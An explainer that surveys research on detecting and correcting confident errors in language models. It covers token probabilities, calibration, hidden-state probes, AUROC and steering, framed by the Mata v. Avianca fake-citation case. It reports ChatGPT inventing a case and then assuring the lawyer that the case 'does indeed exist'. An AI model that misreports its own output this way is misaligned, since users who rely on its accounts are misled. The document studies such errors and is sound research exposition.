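# Letting language models act on signs that an answer is wrong, and where confident errors cost most

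## How does a language model arrive at an answer, and where can a check enter?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to answer questions, and they write wrong answers as fluently and confidently as right ones. Often there is some sign of the mistake when the system answers, either in the numbers inside the model or in a database that a program could have searched, but the system gives the wrong answer anyway. Researchers have built methods to act on these signs. Some change the model's internal computation, some revise or compare answers, and others run an outside check or withhold the answer.

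In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in a New York federal case, asked ChatGPT for cases to support his argument that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for an injury claim. One result was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with the citation 925 F.3d 1339. The citation describes a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. No such decision exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel traced the citation to a different case from a different court, and the docket number to yet another case. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the standard legal databases. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, the colleague who signed the filing, and their firm. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation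 Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions in Delaware, also over authorities that an AI system had invented.

### From text to the next token

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. "Unconstitutional" might become "un", "constitution" and "al", and a citation becomes several short fragments. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers. The list has 4,096 entries in a small model such as LLaMA-7B. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) gives a range of roughly 16,000 to 20,000 for the largest models of 2025.

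These lists go up through a stack of layers, 32 in the small model and, by Press's estimate, 120 to 160 in the large ones. The list that the network holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Each layer does two things to it. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens: in "We were sitting on the river bank", an example from Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, attention from "bank" to "river" separates the riverside from the financial institution. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's list on its own. Both steps add to the list instead of replacing it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the rule for layer ℓ as

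h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. The final hidden state of the last token yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the text ends in the partial citation "925 F.3d 13", and only three continuations of the page number have scores that matter. If those scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They add up to 1 whether or not the right case is at any of those pages. Softmax has no separate output for "there is no such case", so the model can express that only by generating tokens, which compete with all the others for probability.

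The system picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the next pass on the result. It stores its results for earlier tokens, so each new pass only has to process the newest one. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so later computation cannot change the hidden states of earlier tokens.

### Why a judgement can come too late

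After the pass that produces "925", the volume number, the citation has a name but no page, court or year, so a clerk would have nothing to look up. Each later pass takes the name and volume as given and adds something that fits them. The citation can be checked as a whole only after the model produces its last token.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described the same problem for yes-or-no questions in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* ("hallucination" is the field's usual word for invented content). In one example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not a prime number, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). They argue that a model that gives its answer first has to produce it in a single pass, even though the question takes several steps to work out. In their account, the answer then stays in the context, and continuing coherently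 means defending it.

GPT-4 is an old model, but the mechanism comes from token-by-token generation and applies to its successors too. Many newer models write out working before the answer, which gives them more passes before they answer. The working has the same weakness on a smaller scale. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". Later text can contradict the error, but the faulty line remains as input. Many wrong tokens do no damage. In the formal account of *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the error that matters for most language tasks is committing to a meaning from which the right answer can no longer be recovered. For example, a model can still complete a real citation after misspelling a party's name, but it has no correct way to complete one after inventing a party.

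A pass can compute more than the next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, represents possible rhyme words before it begins the second line. A planned word is still far from a finished answer that anyone could check. The same work traced one way fabrications start. Inside that model, a set of patterns that favours declining to answer is active by default, and patterns for familiar names suppress it. This suppression can still happen when the name is familiar but the model has no facts to go with it, and the model then produces a plausible fabrication. It is unknown whether ChatGPT's Varghese arose this way, but it would fit, since the request concerned the Montreal Convention, a real treaty on air travel with plenty of case law.

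A model may also have internal information about an error that doesn't appear in its text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an internal pattern linked to the word "ERROR" that appears while Claude reads code with a bug nobody has pointed out. The next section covers how often models have such information about their own answers. However good the information is, it cannot change words the model has already written. A later judgement can still affect the tokens that follow, where the model may write a retraction, or it can lead to another generation or to an outside program rejecting or replacing the text.

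### Confidence and calibration

The Varghese citation contained no sign that it was wrong. Describing this precisely requires a measure of the model's confidence. Researchers use three main kinds, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) surveys.

The token-probability method scores an answer using the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. If an answer has five tokens at 0.9 each, their product is 0.59. Longer answers get smaller products, so many researchers use a per-token average instead, which here is 0.9. Both scores measure how expected the wording was. After "925" in a citation, "F.3d" is highly expected because real and invented citations share that format. *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out more generally that these probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data, and a plausible string may still be false.

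Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "80%" or "does indeed exist". This is also a sequence of tokens, as *ConfTuner* (2025) points out, so the model generates it by the same process as the answer. Stated confidence can also be combined with the model's token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formula that averages ten confidence levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 60% to level 9 (which counts as 0.95) and 40% to level 7 (0.75), the result is 0.87.

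Measuring agreement among samples means asking the model the same question several times and counting how many answers match in meaning. If seven of ten answers name the same case, the confidence is 0.7. The method is useful because invented answers that differ on every run score low, but an error the model repeats every time scores 1.

The measures can disagree about the same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that whether stated confidence or token probability works better can depend on how the two are compared.

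A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In an example from *ConfTuner*, the true chance of being right is 0.667, so a calibrated model states 67%. Current models often overstate their chances, and *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can make this worse. Calibration is also a property of a set of answers, so it doesn't show which of them are wrong. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ten will be wrong, and those ten will have the same stated confidence as the rest.

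Those ten are confident errors, which are wrong answers with high stated or measured confidence, so the reader can't tell from the answer that it is wrong. Varghese counts only because of its stated confidence. Catching such an error requires another correctness signal, which is any information inside or outside the model that helps predict whether an answer is right.

### Probes and AUROC

One place to look for such a signal is the hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property, such as correctness, from them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes for exactly the kind of error in the Mata case: invented names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, some of them about landmark court cases. A second model with web search then labelled each name, date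 or citation as supported or unsupported, and the probe learned to predict those labels. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where *h* is the hidden state of one token, *w* a list of learned weights, *b* a learned constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invention.

A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Let w = (1.5, −2, 0.5) and b = −0.5. For a token with h = (2, 0.5, 1), the weighted sum is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Adding b gives 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the token is probably invented. For a token with h = (0.5, 1, 1), the total is −1.25 and the probability is 0.22. The probe needs so little arithmetic that it can run within the same pass and score each token as it appears. When a name or date spans several tokens, Obeso and colleagues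 take the highest score among them, because the error may be in only one token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" might be wrong.

Researchers commonly judge a probe, or any other score, by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here the positive cases are the wrong answers. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.88, 0.60 and 0.35, and three right answers 0.50, 0.22 and 0.10. The wrong answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer (the exception is 0.35 against 0.50), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

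AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves it at 0.89, though the scores are then useless as probabilities. AUROC also doesn't determine where to set a cut-off. With the original scores, a cut-off of 0.55 flags two of the three wrong answers and no right ones, while a cut-off of 0.30 flags all three wrong answers and one right one.

### Five places for a check

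A score has no effect without a route, which is a way to change, replace or stop the output. A route can start in five places.

The earliest place a check can enter is inside the forward pass. A program watches the hidden states and, when a probe fires, adds a chosen direction to them before the model produces its next token. Researchers call this steering. In the Varghese example, steering would have to happen at or before the first token of the name, and would aim to turn the sentence towards an admission that the model has no case to cite.

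A second pass feeds the completed answer back to the model for review. Schwartz tried a crude version when he asked whether Varghese was a real case, and the model said it was, although it had invented the case.

A system can also generate several candidate answers and let a verifier choose among them. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts answers, such as another model, a test suite, a proof checker, or a person. If a model is asked ten times for a supporting legal case, it might name ten different ones, and a verifier that rewards agreement would accept none of them. The verifier could pick out a real precedent only if one of the ten runs had produced it.

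A tool check tests the answer against something other than the model's own judgement. For Varghese, a program would look up 925 F.3d 1339 and find *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of the District of Columbia Circuit. The court checked by hand, and the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been party to a case there since electronic filing began in 2010. But a lookup helps only if the result is acted on. Schwartz had searched for the full decision, failed to find it, and put the case before the judge anyway.

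The last place for a check is the decision whether to answer. Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when the risk of error is too high. In the Varghese example, the system would withhold the citation and report that it could not confirm a case on the point. Any of the signals above can trigger abstention, including a probe score or a failed lookup. Someone has to set the cut-off, which depends on how much worse it is to give a false citation than to omit a true one.

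## Does a model hold information about whether its own answer is right?

A model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is right, and a trained probe can usually use it to predict correctness well above chance. Researchers disagree about whether the probe detects something like a judgement of the answer, the difficulty of the question, or how strongly the model associates the words involved. Difficulty and word association would give little warning of a wrong answer to an easy-looking question on a familiar subject.

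### Where the signal is strongest

Early studies mostly probed the last token of a response or of the prompt. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked instead at the words that make the answer right or wrong. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", replacing "Hartford" would make the answer wrong, and replacing "iconic" would not. They call such words the exact answer tokens. Their experiments covered ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (learned numbers). These are some of the AUROCs for one of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct:

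| Source of the score | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Winobias (pronouns) | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The bottom row is evidence that the model contains a signal of whether its answer is correct. The probe beats the token scores by 0.10 on TriviaQA and by more on the other two tasks.

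The second row is a reason for caution, because the probe already reaches 0.76 on TriviaQA at the end of the question, before the model has written any of its answer. Orgad and colleagues take this early signal to reflect the model's general ability to answer the question. The answer adds only 0.09. For Llama 3 8B it adds 0.06, from 0.77 to 0.83. On math, the answer tokens add more, 0.20 for Mistral and 0.23 for Llama.

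The probes also generalized poorly. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, most scores stayed above 0.5, but token scores alone did about as well in most of these tests. Earlier work had taken scores above 0.5 as evidence of a general sense of truth inside the model. Probes transferred well mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A probe for contracts or medical notes would therefore probably need labelled examples from that field.

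### Two answers to the same question

One way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation is to compare answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried, and by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question. The large gains included questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but gave the right one at least once.

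Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned this into a definition of what a model knows. They take a question, a set of right answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and any method of scoring them. The model's knowledge under that method is

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (all right–wrong pairs)

An external method may use only the model's token probabilities, including the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether an answer is correct. An internal method may also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

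In their worked example, they ask Gemma 2 9B "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the six candidate answers are right ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Generation probability gives "BMW" 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it ranks the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs, so K is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is true raises K to 5/8, but "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tie at 0.980. A probe on the hidden states ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

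The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that no person, product or answer appeared in both the training and the test questions, so the probe couldn't have just learned the facts. Internal K beat the best external K in every combination of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, but it varied widely by model, at 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller run with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

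In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. One such answer was "Volvo Buses", which the researchers had to add to the list of candidates by hand.

So the model can hold information that its ordinary output doesn't reveal, but using that information is harder. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", the highest score of the six, but that score was only 0.465. A system that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would have rejected all six. The perfect ranking in that example is also far from typical. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick from the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Perfect selection from the same samples would have reached 44.3%.

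*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes the two comparisons separately, in models that run text through the same layers several times. It tests probes early in the reasoning, before the model has settled on an answer. Across different questions, hidden states add little to a prediction of correctness that accounts for difficulty, but they still distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. This fits the results above fairly well. Much of a probe's score on a mixed test set may come from detecting hard questions, but some of the signal is specific to the answer.

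### Recall and recognition

A person who can't remember an actor's name may guess aloud and realise at once that the guess is wrong. Recalling a name and recognising it are partly separate abilities. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) propose that language models have a similar split, in which generating an answer works like recall and comparing the completed answer with the question works like recognition.

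The formal distinction between first-order and second-order systems comes from neuroscience. In a first-order system, confidence comes from the same signal that chose the answer. If a model always takes its most probable token, that signal always favours the chosen answer, so it can't be used to identify that answer as a mistake. A second-order system adds a partly independent evaluation, which can disagree with the choice.

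Kumaran and colleagues looked for this evaluation in the model's hidden state at the newline that follows the answer. That state can depend on the question and the whole answer but not on anything that comes later, so any judgement found there formed before anyone asked for one.

The main experiment gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The model answered and stated its confidence. In a later prompt it saw its own answer and had to reply Y or N to whether it was correct, and then it answered again. Accuracy went from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model took its most probable token throughout, so a lucky second draw can't explain the gain. (Whether a second pass helps in general is the subject of a later section.)

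The Y/N replies worked much less well as a check. Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers, but it also confirmed 68% of its wrong ones. Of about 1,770 wrong first answers, it flagged some 570 and endorsed the other 1,200. It also flagged about 110 right answers. An N was useful, since it was correct about five times in six. A Y meant little, since around 18% of the endorsed answers were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers before the check. Schwartz's question to ChatGPT about the Varghese case was a check of this kind, and ChatGPT endorsed its wrong answer, as Gemma usually did.

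Kumaran and colleagues then tested what predicts which wrong answers the model will flag. Token probability did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.481, while stated confidence reached 0.737 and a probe on the newline reached 0.958. This supports the second-order account, because the newline carries an evaluation of the answer that token probability lacks.

But that test measures how well a probe predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. A probe this accurate will also predict the model's endorsement of those 1,200 errors. For predicting whether the first answer was right, stated confidence scored 0.74 and token probability 0.76, so the supposedly richer signal had no advantage on that measure.

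Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the changes produced a right one. In predicting which changes would succeed, the combined behavioural signals scored 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, and the newline probe scored 0.614. A score of 0.614 is still so close to guessing that it would be a poor basis for deciding when to revise. The same test gave higher scores elsewhere, 0.774 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.862 for Gemma on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

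They also tested whether the model uses the newline signal. They replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which almost wiped out the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They then restored the original hidden state at the newline alone, in layer 30, and about 74% of the lost ability came back. Removing only the newline's information didn't reduce the ability, apparently because the last answer token carries the same information. Probes could also read the coming verdict at some later positions, but restoring those states recovered none of the ability, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe reads.

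### What else could a probe be reading?

If a model has private information about its own answers, its hidden states should predict its mistakes better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the same questions to two models, for example Llama and Gemma, and trained a probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether Llama would answer correctly.

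On the full test sets, Llama's and Qwen's own states did not predict their mistakes significantly better than other models' states did. Gemma's own states had a small advantage on factual questions, about 0.02 AUROC, but they were also unusually good at predicting the other models' mistakes, which suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general. On maths, no model's own states had an advantage.

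Ashuach and colleagues noticed that on most questions, including around 80% of factual ones, the models were either both right or both wrong. With that much overlap, a probe that predicts one model's correctness from its internal states will also tend to predict the other's. So they retested the probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, each model's own states predicted its correctness better than the other model's states did in all nine factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034. In maths, a model's own states still gave no advantage.

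That is evidence for some private information, but not for much. These probes were applied after the model had read the question but before it answered, so they couldn't have detected an evaluation like the one Kumaran and colleagues found at the newline. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what a model's states reveal once the answer exists than about what they reveal in advance.

A second approach is to collect all the signals that are easy to get without looking inside the model, then measure how much hidden states add. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does this for a Qwen and a Llama model on two tasks. One task depends on whether an identifier exists in a fixed knowledge base, which resembles the problem of invented citations. On that task, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On the other task, multiple-choice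 questions, it raised AUROC by 0.0289 for Qwen and 0.0596 for Llama.

The first pair of gains is tiny. For Qwen, the identity of the identifier already predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.9826, so a probe tested alone on that task would have looked excellent while adding almost nothing. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero, but only Llama's gain on multiple choice passed the study's stricter test, which required the lower end of the uncertainty range to exceed 0.02.

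*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result using features of the prompt, including a coarse category of difficulty. The model answered 62.2% of questions correctly in one category and 19.5% in another, so the category alone is a fairly good predictor of correctness. Hidden states improved accuracy in predicting correctness by 2.4 percentage points across all questions and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure ones, but both changes could be noise. The paper argues that the lack of a clear improvement is to be expected because refusal is a decision inside the model, so some internal state must encode it, while correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent."

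### A change of baseline and a change of title

The choice of comparison seems to have reversed one study's conclusion. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) use a simple probe. They take 50 questions with known answers and subtract the average hidden state for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones. The difference is a direction, and a new answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it.

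Two versions of this work are in circulation. *Correctness Is a Direction*, which appears to be an earlier draft, covers five models and reports large gains from using the direction to pick answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 48% to 80%. The natural interpretation is that the hidden states contain far more information about the correct answer than the output shows.

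The current version, dated October 6, 2026, gives "Mostly Not" as the answer to the question in its title. It covers 12 models and differs from the five-model version mainly in what it counts as the output. The five-model version used cloze scoring, which measures how probable the model finds the wording of each candidate answer after the question, without showing it the options side by side. The current version also uses lettered output, the ordinary exam format in which the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Across 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks, the direction does worse than the best lettered output in all 36 cases, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

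The direction still beats cloze scoring in 34 of those 36 cases, so the older measurements seem sound. But they don't justify inferring hidden knowledge, because cloze scoring elicits so little of what a model knows that beating it shows hardly anything. On these benchmarks, Armstrong and colleagues now describe the direction as a readout of the answer the model would choose anyway.

This doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues' result. One of their external methods was to ask the model whether each answer was true, which did better than generation probability in every setting but still worse than the probe. However, they didn't try showing the model all the candidates at once, and it would be useful to know how much of the 40% gap would remain if they did.

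The five-model study also suggests that a direction built from one answer format may not work well on another. When a direction built from short ARC answers was used to choose among free-form answers to TriviaQA questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%. Perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. The study attributes this to the mismatch between short answers and full sentences.

### Errors that the model has learned

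Averages over all wrong answers also conceal a difference between kinds of error, and this matters most for confident ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, contrast two examples. A model that has no information about a woman named Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", which is a guess with little connection to her. The same model may write that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Here it draws on a strong association between Obama and Chicago, the same one that would let it state correctly that he studied there. (The example is theirs. Obama was born in Honolulu.)

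Cheang and colleagues sorted errors into these two kinds by blocking the attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measuring how far the output probabilities moved. If the probabilities moved by more than the average for correct answers, the error depended heavily on the subject, and they called it an associated hallucination. They called the rest unassociated. On 12,293 prompts, LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

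Detection worked well only for unassociated errors. A probe on the final token separated these from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.69 for associated errors. The AUROC for token probability fell from 0.86 for unassociated errors to 0.49, about chance, for associated ones. In the later layers, the hidden states of associated errors overlapped with those of correct answers. The researchers conclude that hidden states mainly track whether the model is recalling something, and a model can recall a false association as easily as a true fact.

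Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is somewhat circular, because they defined associated errors by their dependence on the subject and then found that the model processes the subject in these errors as it does for facts. But they found the same resemblance when they corrupted other parts of the computation, which had played no role in the labelling. The 0.69 is above chance, so some trace of the error remains, though it is too weak to rely on.

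Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes, but the share was much higher for well-known subjects. It was about 1% for the subjects least viewed on Wikipedia and about 29% for the most viewed. People ask more about famous subjects than obscure ones, so a probe may miss a larger share of errors in daily use than on a test set full of obscure names.

Orgad and colleagues found a related weakness when they sorted TriviaQA questions by how the model behaved over 30 attempts and trained probes to identify each type. Across four models, the probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.90, but the range was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model repeated one wrong answer at least half the time. Measuring agreement among samples would rate those repeated answers as confident. The earlier result, where the probe often picked the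 right answer out of 30, suggests that it is better at choosing between answers than at detecting that a single answer is wrong.

*Not One Belief* (2026) follows Qwen2.5-7B through conversations and finds that a fixed probe's reading moves with the answer the model keeps. If other probes behave this way, they may partly measure commitment to an answer, and would give a high score to an error the model sticks to.

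Results on the TruthfulQA benchmark point the other way. People often get its questions wrong because of common misconceptions, so models should have learned many of the false answers. Yet it is the only benchmark where Armstrong and colleagues' direction beat the model's output, in 11 of 12 models and by as much as 41.3 points. The direction kept 96% of its accuracy when they built it from the answers without the questions, and it also worked on separate true and false statements. One possible explanation is that text about a popular myth often includes the correction, so the model has learned both, while many loose associations, such as one between a person and a city, are never corrected in print. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that larger models' outputs become as accurate as the direction.

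For confident errors, a probe score that indicates a wrong answer therefore deserves more trust than one that indicates a right answer. The signal is likely to be strong when the model has made something up, and weak when it has learned a false association that nothing in the training text corrects. The invented Varghese case is probably easier to detect, though nobody has probed the model that produced it. It would be harder to detect an error in which the model cites a real, much-cited case but gives it the holding of another famous case on the same subject. The name, court and page number would all be genuine, and the model's hidden states might look much as they do when it gets the law right.

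## Can a signal read from inside the model correct the answer?

In most experiments so far, a signal read from inside the model has not been able to correct the answer. Researchers can alter a model's hidden states until an error probe stops detecting an error, but the answers remain about as accurate as before, and sometimes become less accurate. The signal has been more useful as a trigger for another action, such as a retry or a retraction, and as a reward during training.

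### Steering and patching

Steering adds a direction to the hidden states during generation:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the hidden state of one token at one layer, *v* is the direction, and α sets the strength. The direction *v* is often a difference of averages like the one Armstrong and colleagues used, but it can also be the weights of a probe.

The small probe from the first section, with weights *w* = (1.5, −2, 0.5), gave the hidden state (2, 0.5, 1) a probability of 0.88 of belonging to an invention. Subtracting half of *w* changes that state to (1.25, 1.5, 0.75) and lowers the probe's reading to 0.22. The reading had to drop because the probe computes it from the numbers that changed. Whether the model now writes something truer depends on how its later layers use the altered state, and a high AUROC is no evidence about that.

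The hope that a signal inside the model could correct its answer goes back to inference-time intervention, a 2023 method by Li and colleagues. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as guiding hidden states towards "truth directions" to improve accuracy on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA may be unusually favourable, and it is also the only benchmark on which Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction beat the model's own output.

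Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another. Suppose a model solves a problem on its first attempt and fails on its second. A researcher can copy a hidden state from the successful run into the failed one and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the copied state contained something that affects the answer. Kumaran and colleagues used this kind of patch when they restored the newline state.

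### Why a direction can predict an error without causing it

A probe learns whatever separates wrong answers from right ones in its training data, and that may be a by-product of the error rather than its cause. For example, invented citations probably tend to involve unfamiliar names. Removing the signal of unfamiliarity would not give the model a real case to cite. It could make the model more likely to invent one, because in Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model refuses by default and the patterns for familiar names suppress that refusal.

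*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the angle between directions inside a model that detect a signal and directions that control its behaviour. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction separates invented entities from real ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), and another makes the model refuse to answer. The two are about 83 degrees apart, where 90 would mean no alignment. For a simpler behaviour, wrapping output in formatting marks, the detecting and controlling directions coincide.

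Turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal made the model decline 73% and 60% of questions about invented entities in two new categories, with 1.8% false alarms. A refusal would be a good outcome for an error like the Varghese citation, though the lawyer would still have no precedent. The same paper found that the angle doesn't predict which behaviours respond to steering.

### Attempts to steer models towards right answers

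In the most direct test, Roy and colleagues gave 500 TriviaQA questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the average difference in hidden states between right and wrong answers. They added this difference to the hidden state just before the first answer token, at the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. Across all 42 combinations of model and strength, this steering corrected 0% of the wrong answers.

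A result of zero corrections is a little suspicious. Each model got between 180 and 450 questions wrong, so steering every wrong answer at every strength would take more than 14,000 attempts, and disturbing a model usually fixes a few answers by luck, as the studies below show. Roy and colleagues don't describe a control that uses the same procedure to change some other behaviour, so the intervention may have been too weak or badly placed to have much effect. Steering probably also couldn't fix many of the errors because the models had never learned the facts. The smallest model answered 13% of the questions correctly.

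The study also found that token confidence detected errors better than the probe did in the five largest models. The margin for Pythia-6.9B is 0.157 AUROC in the text but 0.101 in the table, and for Qwen2.5-7B it is 0.087 in the text and 0.081 in the table. Orgad and colleagues found the reverse ranking, but they probed the exact answer tokens, while Roy and colleagues probed fixed positions at the start of the response.

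In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that the model solves in written steps. Their probe detected wrong solutions by Qwen2.5-3B with an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 problems, but only 0.800 in a second test of the same model on 89 problems. They then tried four ways of using the signal on the 3B model and its 7B version.

For steering, they scaled the probe's weights to length 1, calling the result ŵ, and subtracted the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

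h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

At α = 1 this removes the error component, and larger values push the state to the opposite side. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, then fell to 47% at α = 8. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 60% to 64% at α = 8. If these tests used about 100 problems, as the round percentages suggest, changes of this size could easily be chance.

The second method generated several solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions per problem, the 3B model reached 62%. A majority vote reached 75%, and perfect selection would have reached 88%. For the 7B model, the probe's picks scored 70%, slightly below a random pick at 72%.

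Much of the probe's AUROC of above 0.9 probably reflects the difficulty of the problems, as with the probes in the previous section, which would explain why it chooses so badly. On the same problem, the 3B model's wrong solutions scored only about half a standard deviation higher than its right ones. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65.

Asking the models to retry every answer lowered each one's accuracy by 3 points. Yuan and colleagues also tested a perfect trigger, which prompted a retry only when the answer was wrong, and it raised accuracy by 1 point. Better detection would therefore have added almost nothing here, because the models rarely got the answer right on the second attempt.

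Patching, which replaces hidden states in a failed solution with those from a correct one, did the most damage. It lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two states lowered it to 0%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but patching is a poor test of that. Two solutions to the same problem use different words and intermediate results, so a state copied from one doesn't fit the text of the other. The drop in accuracy mainly shows that whole states can't be swapped between runs.

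Their results include an exception, in which subtracting only the error direction in the patching test raised the 7B model's score from 33% to 47%. These figures are consistent with a set of 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems. That is too few to count as a success, and most of the other differences are also too small to count as failures.

### A larger test on medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, avoids several of these weaknesses. The study tests Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and focuses on those the model answers correctly in at least six of ten attempts but gets wrong in some long chain of reasoning, so lack of knowledge can't explain the errors. A probe detects these errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, so the signal is real but weak.

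Liu tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layer, number of layers and strength. None reliably improved accuracy. Directions aimed at the specific type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (uncertainty range −2.8 to +2.4). A majority vote over ten attempts gained 7.4 points on the same questions, so there was room for improvement.

Steering did change between 38% and 56% of answers in the runs that Liu examined closely. The same code also worked in a control test, where steering along a refusal direction changed how often the model refused. Steering along the general direction from wrong answers to right ones lowered the score by 12.1 points.

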